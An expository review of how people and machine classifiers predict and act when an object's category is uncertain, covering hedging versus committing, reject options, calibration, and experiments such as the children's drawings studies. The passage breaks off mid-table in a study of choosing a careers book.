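# Reasoning when a situation's category is uncertain: hedging and committing in people and AI systems

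## The problem and the standard for a good answer

People and machines often have to predict something about an object, or act on it, before they know what kind of object it is. For example, a half-covered thing on a desk may be a pen or a pencil. Someone jotting down a note can ignore the difference, since either will write, but it matters to someone about to sign a legal document. Zhu and Murphy (2013), in *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, use this example to distinguish doubt about what a thing is from doubt about what it can do, since the first does not always lead to the second.

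A category is a group of things that a reasoner treats as alike, such as pens, dogs or influenza infections. Categories are useful mainly because they support predictions. A person who hears that a neighbour has bought a dog expects it to bark without having met it. Psychologists use the term category-based induction for predicting an unseen property of a thing from the category it seems to belong to. When a thing could belong to several categories, the most likely one is called the target category. A reasoner hedges by letting every candidate category count in proportion to its probability, and commits by predicting or acting as if one candidate, usually the target category, were certainly right.

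A reasoner can commit to one category and still know the odds. A person can think an object is 70% likely to be a pen and still try to sign with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* makes a related distinction between full belief, which is all-or-nothing, and partial belief, which comes in degrees. It adds suspended judgement for someone who believes neither a claim nor its negation. Committing resembles full belief, hedging resembles partial belief, and suspended judgement corresponds in practice to abstaining, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to someone else.

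Predictions and actions need to be hedged differently. A hedged prediction averages what the candidate categories imply, weighting each by its probability. Averaging works for predictions but often fails badly for actions. If an obstacle calls for steering left under one category and right under another, the average is to steer straight into it. A hedged action is instead one that turns out acceptably under every category that remains plausible, such as fetching a second pen before a signing in case the first doesn't work.

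### Predicting with several categories

The rule for a hedged prediction is the law of total probability:

P(property) = sum over categories of P(property given category) × P(category)

The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari* applies this standard to a car that is equally likely to be a Ferrari or a Lotus. Suppose every Ferrari is red and one Lotus in ten is. The probability that the car is red is then 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 55%. The same method gives a weighted average when the unknown is a quantity. In *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross take a passing car that is probably a Nissan and possibly a Hyundai. The best estimate of its fuel economy is the average of the Nissan and Hyundai figures, weighted by the probability of each make, although that estimate may not be true of either car.

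The psychologist John Anderson proposed this rule in 1991 to explain how people make inferences. The rule is part of his rational model of categorization, which assumes that human thinking is close to the best available solution to the problems the environment poses. Most people in later experiments did not follow the rule, but the model is still a common point of comparison, and *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) tests a new theory against it. Murphy and colleagues' own results count against the rule as a description of what people do, but they accept it as the standard for what people should do.

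The short form of the rule relies on an unstated assumption that what the reasoner has already seen is evidence about the property only through what it reveals about the category. If the passing car trails black smoke, that is evidence of a diesel engine whatever the make. The relevant figure is then the share of diesels among smoking Nissans, and using the share among all Nissans would be misleading.

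A little algebra shows how far a committed prediction strays from a hedged one. If the target category has probability p, the hedged prediction equals the committed prediction plus

(1 − p) × [P(property given the alternatives) − P(property given the target category)]

The correction is the remaining doubt multiplied by the difference between the predictions under each category. If either is close to zero, committing and hedging give nearly the same number. For the note-taker with the pen or pencil, the difference is zero, so the doubt doesn't change the answer. For the car, the correction is 0.5 × (0.1 − 1.0), or −0.45, so a reasoner who commits to "Ferrari" answers 100%, while the hedged answer is 55%.

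Both reasoners would still guess "red" if they had to name a colour. Committing to one category is less likely to cause an error when the answer is a guess than when it is a probability, but it still can. Suppose the other car is a Nissan with probability 0.6 and otherwise a Hyundai, and that 55% of Nissans and 10% of Hyundais are diesels. A reasoner who correctly picks Nissan as the target category and commits to it will guess "diesel". But the hedged probability of a diesel is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 37%, so "not a diesel" is the better guess.

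### Acting when the costs are unequal

Choosing an action requires considering losses as well as probabilities. Suppose a driver sees an object on the road ahead that is harmless debris with probability 0.9 and dangerous to hit with probability 0.1. Driving on has a loss of 0 if the object is harmless and 100 if it is dangerous. Slowing down has a loss of 5 either way. The expected loss of an action is its average loss across the categories, weighted by their probabilities.

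| Action | Cost if harmless (0.9) | Cost if dangerous (0.1) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Slow down | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask first, at price c | c | c + 5 | c + 0.5 |

A driver who commits to "harmless" compares a loss of 0 with a loss of 5 and drives on. The driver is right that the object is probably harmless, but the choice still doubles the expected loss. This is hard to learn from experience, because nine times out of ten nothing happens.

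Driving on is the better choice only when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 5, where p is the probability that the object is harmless. That requires p above 0.95. At 0.96, the driver who commits and the driver who hedges both drive on, but at 0.94 only the driver who commits does. The threshold depends entirely on the losses assigned to the outcomes. If the loss from a collision were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.995.

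Asking means doing anything that settles the category before the driver has to choose, such as taking a longer look, checking a second sensor or making a radio call. Asking adds a loss of c, and the driver then slows only if the object is dangerous, which adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average. The total, c + 0.5, is lower than the loss of 5 from slowing down without asking whenever c is below 4.5. This assumes that the answer is always right and arrives in time.

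Asking is most valuable when the options are closest in value. At a probability of 0.95, where driving on and slowing down are equally good, a perfect answer is worth 4.75. At 0.5 it is worth 2.5, because the driver would slow down without asking and the answer can only save an unnecessary delay. At 0.99 it is worth 0.95. An answer that could not change the action is worth nothing, however uncertain the category is.

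### When committing is reasonable

The debris calculation takes a few seconds on paper, but many real problems have far more candidates. In Anderson's model, the reasoner also has to work out how objects group into categories. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) point out in *Rational approximations to rational models* that the number of possible groupings grows rapidly with the number of objects. There are 52 ways to sort five objects into groups and 115,975 ways to sort ten. An exact reasoner would have to weigh all of them and update the weights each time a new object appeared.

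Sanborn and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, the particle filter. It keeps a few sampled hypotheses, called particles, and revises them as new objects arrive. With enough particles, it can approximate the exact answer to any desired accuracy. The version that described human inferences well across several existing data sets kept only one particle. That is close to committing, although the method draws its one hypothesis at random according to the probabilities, so it does not always choose the most likely one. The best number of particles depends on how scarce computing time is and how serious errors are.

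So a reasoner who commits may be making sensible use of limited time and memory. This argument is strong for a learner sorting dozens of objects, who loses little by making a mistake and can revise at the next object. It is much weaker for the driver, who has only two categories to consider, one of which brings a loss twenty times as large as the loss from taking the precaution. A driver with no time to calculate can also follow a rule worked out in advance, which for this road is to slow down.

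### Declining to answer

A system that only has to name a category can sometimes decline to name one, which engineers call a reject option. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace this option back to 1970, when C. K. Chow published an optimal rule for it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

Chow's reject rule minimizes expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If the most likely category has probability m, answering has an expected loss of 1 − m. Rejecting has a lower expected loss when 1 − m is greater than c, so the system should reject whenever m is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers only when it is more than 80% sure, and the decision is the same whether it is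 88% or 96% sure.

With two categories, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a forced guess has at most a 0.5 chance of being wrong. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) notes that Chow's rule therefore never rejects when the penalty for a rejection is at least half the penalty for an error. Mathematics does not determine c. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) describes it as a safety threshold that the user should set by weighing the inconvenience of a rejection against the consequences of a mistake. A stricter threshold reduces errors among the answers but leaves more cases unanswered.

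The probability of the top category is the quantity that matters, and a general measure of how spread out the probabilities are can mislead. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) shows that the two can rank cases in opposite orders when there are three or more categories. For example, one object might have category probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, is higher for the second object (1.37 bits against 1), but the best guess about it is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for the first.

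The road example has the same structure. Slowing down is one-twentieth as bad as a collision, which gives the same threshold as before, 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. But slowing down is an action, and the driver may have no way to abstain in the strict sense. A medical classifier can pass a scan to a doctor, and the patient is no worse off for a short wait. Without a decision, a car continues at its present speed, which amounts to driving on.

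### Where the uncertainty comes from

A 50% probability for each of two categories can reflect different situations. Suppose cardboard boxes are harmless to hit and wooden crates are dangerous. A driver who has seen hundreds of both may still be unable to tell them apart at a distance because they look the same from there. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty. More examples of boxes and crates will not reduce it. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that a new kind of measurement can, and asking first is one way to get such a measurement.

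A driver who has only ever seen one crate is uncertain for lack of evidence. This is called epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, and more examples reduce it. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes an image classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. It does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and training it on more pictures of cats would fix this. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that an ordinary classifier may output 0.5 both when categories overlap and when it lacks evidence. The paper proposes a classifier that also estimates how much evidence the 0.5 is based on.

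The object may also be neither a box nor a crate. Many researchers count this as epistemic uncertainty too, but it needs a different response because more examples of boxes and crates won't help. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a model declines to answer because it cannot classify similar cases correctly, from novelty rejection, where the case is too unlike anything in the training data. Conformal prediction produces both kinds. It tries each label in turn, measures how odd the object would look under that label compared with past examples, and keeps every label under which the object is not too odd. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) explain in *Classification with Reject Option* that, with two possible labels, keeping both signals ambiguity and keeping neither signals novelty. The method's guaranteed error rate assumes that new cases come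 from the same source as the old ones, and a new kind of object puts that assumption in doubt.

### When none of the categories fits

The law of total probability holds only if the categories cover every possibility, as "harmless" and "dangerous" do. Most classifiers use lists that leave some possibilities out, such as "box" and "crate". A model trained on cats and dogs works as though nothing else existed, which Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption. The final step in such a classifier, the softmax function, turns its scores into numbers that add up to one. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) therefore interprets each number as the probability of a category given that the object belongs to one of the known categories. If the object belongs to none of them, that condition is false, but the number can still be high. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) attributes overconfident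 errors on new categories to the closed-set assumption.

In a made-up example, boxes and crates are equally common on a road, and the object ahead is a fallen exhaust pipe. One box in 1,000 looks like this object, as does one crate in 100,000. Both categories fit very badly, but "box" fits a hundred times better than "crate", so the formula gives it a probability of 99%. Driving on then appears to have an expected loss of 1, against 5 for slowing down.

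The driver can fix this by keeping some probability for "none of these". Suppose the driver gives it 5% before looking, and one in 100 things that are neither boxes nor crates looks like this. The same calculation now gives about 48% for a box, under 1% for a crate and 51% for none of these. If half of all unfamiliar things are dangerous, the chance of danger is about 26%, and the expected loss of driving on rises from 1 to 26.

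Erlygin and colleagues describe a formal method for systems that recognise faces, voices or texts from a gallery of known classes. They reserve a share of the prior probability, β, for unknown identities and spread it evenly over every appearance the system can represent, so that an input resembling nobody in the gallery is classified as "unknown". But a badly blurred picture of a known person also resembles nobody in the gallery, so the system may reject it with great confidence. To correct this, they add a penalty for rejections based on diffuse evidence that doesn't point to a specific unknown identity.

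Whatever the value of β, the formula also needs P(property given "none of these"), and the reasoner has no examples from which to estimate it. The figure of one half for unfamiliar things was a guess, so a hedged prediction that uses it is not very reliable. The decision depends less on the guess, because with the numbers above, slowing down remains the better choice unless fewer than about 9% of unfamiliar things are dangerous.

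The related but broader term "out-of-distribution input" means any input unlike those in the system's training data. The exhaust pipe is one, and so is a drawing of a dog given to a classifier trained only on photographs, even though "dog" is on its list and is the right answer. Valdenegro-Toro describes a model given such an input as extrapolating, and considers failure almost certain. Ideally, the model's stated uncertainty would rise with the input's distance from the training data. Some networks instead drift towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise average training loss if given for every input.

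### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The calculations so far assume that the probabilities are accurate. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the objects to which it assigns a 0.9 probability of being harmless are harmless. Miscalibration does damage when it moves a probability across a decision threshold. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.97 for a group of objects when only 90% of them are harmless. A driver who trusts it drives on, expecting an average loss of 3 rather than the 5 from slowing down, but the actual average loss is 10. If the detector had given 0.93 for the same objects, it would still have been wrong, but the driver would have slowed down, just as they would have at the correct value of 0.9.

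A good answer must be calibrated and must also distinguish risky cases from safe ones. If 90% of objects on the road are harmless, a detector that gives every object a 0.9 probability of being harmless is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a cardboard box from a concrete block. Erlygin and colleagues therefore treat calibration and ranking risky cases above safe ones as separate goals.

A system that is well calibrated on familiar inputs may also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who corrupted test images at five levels of severity and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy for several methods of estimating uncertainty. No method lowered its confidence enough to fully match its falling accuracy, and the gap widened as the corruption grew worse. It widened least for ensembles, which combine several separately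 trained networks. Valdenegro-Toro's notes also include a 2025 test in which researchers showed the AI model Claude increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Claude first named the bridge, then answered "Kyoto, Japan", and then Lake Como in Italy, and its stated confidence never fell below 60%. A designer who tests a 0.95 threshold on ordinary roads therefore learns little about how it will perform when there is something strange on the road.

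## How people predict: the children's drawings experiments

In 1994 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross published experiments on whether people make hedged predictions. They showed volunteers several groups of geometric shapes and told them that each group was a sample of one child's drawings. Then they described one feature of a new drawing, such as that it was a triangle, and asked what colour it probably was. In some experiments they first asked which child had drawn it. The volunteers could look at the drawings while they answered, so poor memory cannot explain a poor prediction.

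*A Priming Model of Category-based Feature Inference* (Hiatt, 2017) describes the first of these experiments. Bob had drawn more triangles than any other child, and his triangles were most likely to be black. Two other children had also drawn both triangles and black shapes. A square was most likely to be John's and most likely to be white, but no other child had drawn both squares and white shapes. Someone who considered all the children should therefore have been more confident that a triangle was black than that a square was white. The 29 volunteers were equally confident of both, at 53% on average.

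That would happen if people considered only one child, but it could also happen if they hedged a little and the confidence ratings were too crude to show it. Murphy and Ross (2010), in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, avoided this problem by using drawings for which committing and hedging lead to different answers, so a single answer gives some indication of how the person reached it.

### Federico and Cyrus

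In one display from Murphy and colleagues, only two children drew squares. Federico drew seven, four striped and three black. (The volunteers saw colours, which the printed version replaces with patterns.) Cyrus drew four, all black, since the text of a later experiment describes everything he drew as black. The volunteers learned of a new square and said which child had most likely drawn it, how probable that was, and what colour they thought it was.

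| | Chance of having drawn the square | Striped | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico | 7/11 (64%) | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Cyrus | 4/11 (36%) | 0 | 1 |
| Both, weighted | | 4/11 (36%) | 7/11 (64%) |

Federico is the target category. Someone who commits to him predicts stripes, with a probability of 4/7, or 57%. Someone who hedges predicts black, with a probability of 7/11, or 64%, which is the sum of 7/11 × 3/7 for Federico and 4/11 × 1 for Cyrus. If new squares followed the proportions in the display, "black" would be right seven times in eleven and "striped" four times. Committing is a mistake here because it changes the guess as well as the confidence in it.

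In the 2010 experiment, people gave the hedged answer to such problems only 30% of the time. Of the 47 participants, 7 hedged consistently and 22 consistently relied on the most likely child alone. Participants knew they might have the wrong child, since they put the chance that it was Federico at around 65%. They must have noticed Cyrus's squares to reach that figure, yet most of them then ignored those squares when they predicted the colour. However, Murphy and Ross found that people did consult several categories when the most likely one gave no clear answer, as would happen if Federico had used the two colours equally often.

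In a second experiment, Murphy and Ross asked people to write down a probability for each of the four children instead of naming the most likely one. A typical answer was 70% for Federico, 30% for Cyrus and zero for the others. With this small change to the questions, the share of hedged predictions rose sharply, to 87%.

The 30% and the 87% came from separate experiments with different participants, so Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 48 people, randomly assigning each to one set of questions or the other. Those who answered the standard questions hedged 34% of the time, compared with 69% for those who wrote down every probability. The two groups estimated the odds almost identically, giving the likeliest child 70% and 68% on average, and differed only in how they then used those estimates.

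Some of the hedged answers were probably mistakes. People can easily miscount shapes on a crowded page, and someone who miscounts Federico's squares may answer "black" without thinking about Cyrus. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers altered the second child's drawings so that they no longer favoured either colour. The answer that had counted as hedged was now wrong, but people still gave it 12% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary displays. About a third of the apparent hedging may therefore be due to error. Murphy and colleagues estimate that around a quarter of answers to the standard questions do combine categories. These answers come largely from the same people. In two of the experiments, 23% and 25% of the participants hedged consistently.

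### Why writing down every probability helps

A person who writes "35%" next to Cyrus's name has worked out that Cyrus matters and can also see the percentage while predicting the colour. Murphy and colleagues tried to find out which of these increases hedging. They told 15 people the probabilities, for example that a new figure was 67% likely to be Jordan's and 33% likely to be Adam's, and asked them to predict its shape. Another 15 answered the standard questions. If having the information were enough, the group given the probabilities should have hedged more. It hedged 32% of the time and the standard group 47%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. In a pilot study with 30 people, the rates were 39% and 40%.

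The researchers conclude that people have to work out the second probability for themselves. They call this a commitment to the category, meaning that the person has accepted it as relevant, which is almost the opposite of committing to one category and dropping the rest. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers left out the new figure's known feature, such as its being orange, to stop people from calculating their own probabilities. Someone answering the standard questions could reach the hedged answer by counting the shapes of all the orange figures on the page. Someone who knew only the probabilities couldn't take this shortcut, which may have hidden some benefit of the information.

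People often stick to one category even when they have no reason to prefer it. In another display, Lindsey and Monique had each drawn seven empty figures, so a new empty figure was equally likely to be by either. Hearts were the best guess, because six of the 14 empty figures were hearts. But Lindsey had drawn more empty circles than empty hearts, and Monique's most common shape was the triangle. On average, participants put the probability that the child they named had drawn the new figure at 50.5%, and three-quarters of these ratings were exactly 50%. Yet they hedged by choosing hearts only 48% of the time, almost the same as the 47% rate of hedging for displays where one child was clearly more likely. When they didn't choose hearts, they always chose the shape that fitted the child they had just named. When one child's drawings were printed above the other's, 14 of the 16 participants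 favoured the child whose drawings were on top.

Asking people about a less likely child can even make their predictions worse. Tony had drawn ten black figures and George seven, and people had to predict the shape of a new black figure. Tony's drawings suggested a circle and George's a heart, but both children's drawings combined suggested a diamond. The researchers asked for the probability that one particular child had drawn the new figure, and warned that the question was not a hint about who had drawn it.

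| Child in the question | Tony's shape | George's shape | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony (more likely) | 55% | 7% | 35% |
| George (less likely) | 2% | 57% | 42% |

Asking about George reminded people of him, but many then forgot about Tony. The effect persisted even when the question concerned a child who had drawn nothing with the relevant feature. People rated the chance that this child was the artist at 2%, but in 54% of these cases they then predicted a feature that was common in that child's drawings and absent from those of the likeliest child. Ten of the 20 participants always did this, and eight never did. In the main task, those eight gave the hedged answer 79% of the time, whichever child the question mentioned.

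People might understand hedging but not think of it in time. The researchers tested this by printing several lines of reasoning next to the question and letting 20 people choose the best. One line of reasoning explained step by step why the drawings of both children mattered. People chose it in 14 of 40 cases, and in 18 they chose the argument that considered only the most likely child. Many people who committed were therefore not just being hasty, since they preferred that reasoning even when they could read the alternative.

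Murphy and colleagues propose that people predict using whichever categories they have in mind at the time. Naming Federico makes people think only of him, a question about George makes them think of George, and writing a probability for every child makes them think of all the relevant ones. This accounts for most of the results without assuming that anyone understands the principle. It fits less well with the people who read that Adam had a 33% chance and then ignored him, and the researchers admit they explained that result only after seeing it.

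### Counting squares instead of weighing children

A person can answer "black" in the Federico problem without thinking about the children at all, because seven of the eleven squares on the page are black. Ignoring the children always gives the same answer as hedging when the reasoner counts only the squares. Hedging multiplies each child's share of the squares by the fraction of that child's squares that are black, which gives that child's black squares divided by all the squares. Adding up the children then gives the black share of all the squares. Konovalova and Le Mens (2016), in *Predictions with Uncertain Categorization*, see this as a basic limitation of experiments with features such as shape and colour. Such experiments can show that someone has committed to one child, but they cannot easily distinguish someone who weighs every child from someone who ignores them all.

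Some psychologists think people normally ignore the categories. Papadopoulos, Hayes and Newell argued in 2011 that people look for examples that share the known feature and note what else those examples have in common, whichever category they come from. Murphy and colleagues cite one experiment from that work in which 98% of predictions fitted this strategy. But when their own participants chose among printed lines of reasoning, only 4 of 40 choices were for counting the squares, and in a second display only 8% were for the equivalent strategy. Choosing an argument is weak evidence of how people reason when nobody asks them to justify themselves, but predictions in the earlier experiments were mostly committed, which also counts against the idea that everybody counts squares. The two laboratories used different displays, different numbers of categories, and students in different countries,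 and Murphy and colleagues do not try to say which of these differences matters.

Experience with the categories seems to be part of what leads people to use them. Griffiths, Hayes and Newell (2012), in *Feature-based versus category-based induction with uncertain categories*, first tried groups whose members resembled one another more closely, in case people had ignored the earlier groups because they seemed arbitrary. People still relied on shared features. In a second experiment, the researchers trained people to sort examples into the categories before asking for predictions, and these people relied more on the categories. A child's name above a set of new shapes may mean little to people because they haven't had the years of practice with it that most people have had with categories like dogs and cars.

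The same strategy may explain some results that looked like hedging. An earlier study suggested that people consider several categories when they have to predict quickly. *Speeded induction under uncertainty* (2010) reports two experiments in which fast predictions followed how often features occurred together, regardless of category. People under time pressure may avoid the mistake of committing to a single category because they predict before choosing one.

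Nosofsky (2015), in *An Exemplar-Model Account of Feature Inference from Uncertain Categorizations*, combines categories and examples in one model. In an exemplar model, people predict from remembered examples, giving the most weight to those most similar to the new object. Nosofsky adds that once someone chooses a category, its label becomes another feature of the object. After a person answers "Federico", the new square resembles Federico's squares in two ways and Cyrus's in only one.

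A simplified calculation shows how this could produce both kinds of answer. Let each of Federico's squares count as 1 and each of Cyrus's as s, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower the more the label matters. The evidence for stripes is then 4, and the evidence for black is 3 + 4s. If the label makes no difference, s is 1 and the evidence favors black by 7 to 4. If only the label matters, s is 0 and the evidence favors stripes by 4 to 3. The answer changes at s = 0.25, so the person predicts stripes only if each of Cyrus's squares counts for less than a quarter of one of Federico's. On this view, people don't have to decide whether to hedge, and those who seem to commit may be reasoning the same way as those who seem to hedge, but with a different value of s.

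If naming a child has this effect, people should commit less when they aren't asked to name one. Two of the 1994 experiments used the same kind of display with and without asking who had drawn the figure. According to Hiatt, 82% of the people who first named a child gave the answer that fitted the most likely child, compared with 58% of those who made the prediction without naming one. Nosofsky believes that the exemplar model can help interpret such procedural effects, but Hiatt notes that Nosofsky's analysis does not cover this one.

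Hiatt's own model, a computer simulation of memory, accounts for this through priming, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall. The model retrieves the drawing that receives the most priming and takes its answer from that drawing. When only the known feature is in mind, it gives some priming to every drawing with that feature. When a child's name is also in mind, that child's drawings get more. The model gave the answer that fit the most likely child in 50% of runs without the question and 80% with it, close to the figures for people.

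### Picking one category at random

Konovalova and Le Mens avoided the counting problem by using continuous measurements. Their participants played biochemists studying two made-up hormones, Rexin and Protropin, in the blood of rats and mice. In the 2016 experiment, the rats averaged 80 for Rexin and 60 for Protropin, and the mice averaged 50 and 70. Within each species, the two levels were unrelated. Participants studied charts of both species and then received 48 blood samples whose labels had supposedly been erased. They saw each sample's Rexin level and predicted its Protropin level.

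The strategies now lead to different patterns of answers. A person who ignores the species sees that high Rexin tends to go with low Protropin, and gives answers that fall in a straight line as Rexin rises. A person who commits to the more likely species answers 70 up to a Rexin level of 65 and 60 above it. A person who hedges gives answers that move smoothly from 70 to 60 around that level. Anderson's rational model, which predicts hedging, best described 64% of the 28 participants. Ignoring the species and committing to one each best described 18%.

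This is much more hedging than Murphy and Ross found, but in a second experiment most participants still gave the likelier species too much weight. Konovalova and Le Mens modeled the weight people gave each species as its probability raised to a power, α. When α is 1, the weights are correct. When α is 2, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, so the likelier species gets 84% of the total weight instead of 70%. The value of α was above 1 for 71% of participants when they only predicted the hormone level, 83% when they first had to choose between "mouse" and "rat", and 62% when they indicated the species on a sliding scale that allowed for uncertainty. These differences are in the direction expected from the effect of naming a child, but they were too small to be statistically reliable.

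People's answers could fit Anderson's model well even if they did not average the two species in their heads. For an ambiguous sample, the model predicts answers spread around both typical values. A person who picked one species at random for each sample, in proportion to its probability, and then gave that species' value would produce a similar spread over many samples. Konovalova and Le Mens state that their model does not specify how people carry out the computation.

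A later set of experiments by the same researchers, published in 2017, suggests that people do pick one species. Here the two species' typical Protropin levels were 55 and 75. According to the Psychonomic Society's account of the work, people's answers in the ambiguous range switched between these two values, with none in between, and they gave each value more often when its species was more probable. The account concludes that people considered both species when choosing one, then based that prediction on it alone. This is close to the one-particle method of Sanborn and colleagues.

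Averages hide the difference between picking and hedging. Suppose a sample has a 70% chance of coming from the species with a level of 75 and a 30% chance of coming from the one with 55. Ignoring variation within each species, three people would do as follows over many such samples:

| Strategy | Answers | Average answer | Matches the true species | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Always 69 | 69 | Never | 84 |
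| Commit to the likelier species | Always 75 | 75 | 70% | 120 |
| Pick in proportion to probability | 75 in 70% of cases, 55 in 30% | 69 | 58% | 168 |

The person who picks and the person who hedges give the same answer on average, so a graph of group averages would show hedging even if nobody had hedged. But picking has twice the squared error of hedging, and it finds the right species less often than committing to the likelier one. Its advantage is that the person needs to keep only one species in mind at a time, and their answers over many predictions still partly reflect the odds, which doesn't help with a single important prediction.

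Random picking might also account for some of the hedged answers in the drawings experiments. A person who picks Federico 64% of the time and Cyrus 36% of the time would answer "black" in 36% of cases without combining the two children, and the standard groups in two experiments gave that answer 34% and 35% of the time. The Tony and George display helps distinguish random picking from combining because George's shape differs from the hedged answer. People who picked at random would often have picked George and answered "heart". When the question mentioned Tony, only 7% answered "heart", while 35% answered "diamond", the answer that comes from combining the two children. So random picking cannot explain most of the hedged answers in that experiment, although some of the people who gave them may have been counting black figures.

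Murphy and Ross usually made people name a child before making a prediction, which gave them a category to stick to. In the hormone task that the Psychonomic Society describes, people didn't have to name a species, so they were free to change categories from one sample to the next.

### Explanations that people treat as true or false

People also ignore the less likely category in settings more lifelike than children's drawings and made-up hormones. Chen, Ross and Murphy (2014), in *Decision making under uncertain categorization*, describe earlier studies with stories about a stranger who was probably an estate agent. In one version he might instead have been a cable repair worker, and in another a burglar. Readers estimated the chance that he would be interested in how sturdy the doors were. A burglar has far more reason to be interested than a repair worker, but in most conditions the estimates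 did not differ between the two versions.

People also do this when the uncertainty is about causes. *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020) reports eight studies in which people learned of two hypotheses that both fitted the facts, one more plausible than the other. People agreed that the less plausible hypothesis might be true, but ignored it when they used the hypotheses to predict something else. The researchers use the term "belief digitization" for treating an uncertain belief as either true or false as soon as another inference depends on it.

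*Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) had earlier described some of these studies in detail. In one, a lake has lost both its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails cause both losses, scuta snails cause only the loss of sculpin, and aspera snails cause only the loss of crayfish, so the lake has either juga snails or both of the other kinds. People tend to prefer a single cause, and on average participants gave juga snails a probability of 66% and the other explanation 34%. They also read that each explanation "occasionally" or "usually" led to a growth of bacteria, and estimated the chance that the lake had this growth.

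When both explanations led to bacteria only occasionally, the average estimate was 60%. Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for juga snails raised it to 71%. On the previous page, people had written down a one-in-three chance for the explanation involving the other two snails, making it about half as likely as the juga explanation. The same change for those two snails should therefore have had about half as much effect, but the average estimate was 59%, which suggests that people gave that explanation no weight when predicting.

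This is surprising after the drawings experiments, where writing down every probability usually led people to hedge. People looking at drawings work out the probabilities by finding Cyrus's squares, which they also need for the next question. In the snail problem, people can judge how likely an explanation is without thinking about bacteria. This difference fits Murphy and colleagues' idea that useful information has to be in mind at the right moment, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and no experiment here compared them directly.

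The last two experiments in the 2015 paper tested whether people could hedge if they had all the numbers. Both gave juga snails about a 65% chance and scuta snails about 35%, and participants did not have to choose between a simple explanation and a complicated one. One group read only the words "occasionally" and "usually". The other also read that these meant about 20% and 80% of the time. The table shows the average estimates for the chance of bacteria, and the answers people would get from the numbers by committing or by hedging.

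| Bacteria with juga / with scuta | Words only | With numbers | Committed answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally / occasionally | 66% | 34% | 20% | 20% |
| Usually / occasionally | 71% | 65% | 80% | 59% |
| Occasionally / usually | 61% | 48% | 20% | 41% |

When the problem used only words, people again ignored the less likely snail. When it used numbers, changing the figure for scuta snails raised people's estimates by 14 points, and changing the figure for juga snails raised them by 30. Full hedging would have raised them by 21 and 39 points, respectively. People responded too little to both figures, but they gave the two snails roughly the right weight relative to each other, so they were able to hedge at least approximately. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a complete set of numbers makes people see the question as a maths problem.

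Both groups knew how likely each of the two snails was, but only the group that also had figures for the bacteria used the snail probabilities properly. Similarly, giving people the 67% and 33% probabilities for Jordan and Adam did not improve their predictions about drawings. Telling someone how likely each category is may do little good unless they can also see what each category implies. In the 2020 paper, Johnson and colleagues attribute the problem to the effort of imagining outcomes, because a person who keeps two hypotheses open has to simulate two different worlds. In *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, Johnson and Hill also found the problem when people predicted asset prices.

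### Choosing an action

Chen and colleagues wondered whether people would be more careful when they had to choose what to do. An earlier study they describe gave some reason to expect this. People deciding which of two cars to buy gathered comparable information about both, while people working out which of two kinds of car they were looking at did not.

In one of their stories, a professor named Marjorie is about to meet a student and has room in her bag for only one careers book. She can't remember which student is coming, but 65% of her class study science and 35% study business. Participants see how many students of each kind find each book useful, then choose one for her. In the first experiment, they chose between Smith's book, which was useful to 65% of science students and 3% of business students, and Jones's, which was useful to 41% and 78%. Someone who commits to "science" takes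 Smith's book, although it has a 43% chance of being useful overall and Jones's has a 54% chance.

The 72 participants took the hedged option in 56% of such stories. In other versions, the more likely category had a probability of 90 to 95%, which made Smith the better choice. People still chose Jones or its equivalent 24% of the time. Some of them may have ignored the probabilities and averaged the two figures for each book, which gives 60% for Jones and 34% for Smith. Others may have chosen at random, or considered only the less likely category, for which Jones was the best book.

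A second pair of experiments added a third book to separate these possibilities. Participants also had to report the probabilities correctly before they chose.

| Book | Useful to science students | Useful to business students | Overall, at 65/35 | Overall, at 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 87% | 3% | 58% | 83% |
| Kendall | 1% | 96% | 34% | 6% |
| Jones | 66% | 86% | 73% | 67% |

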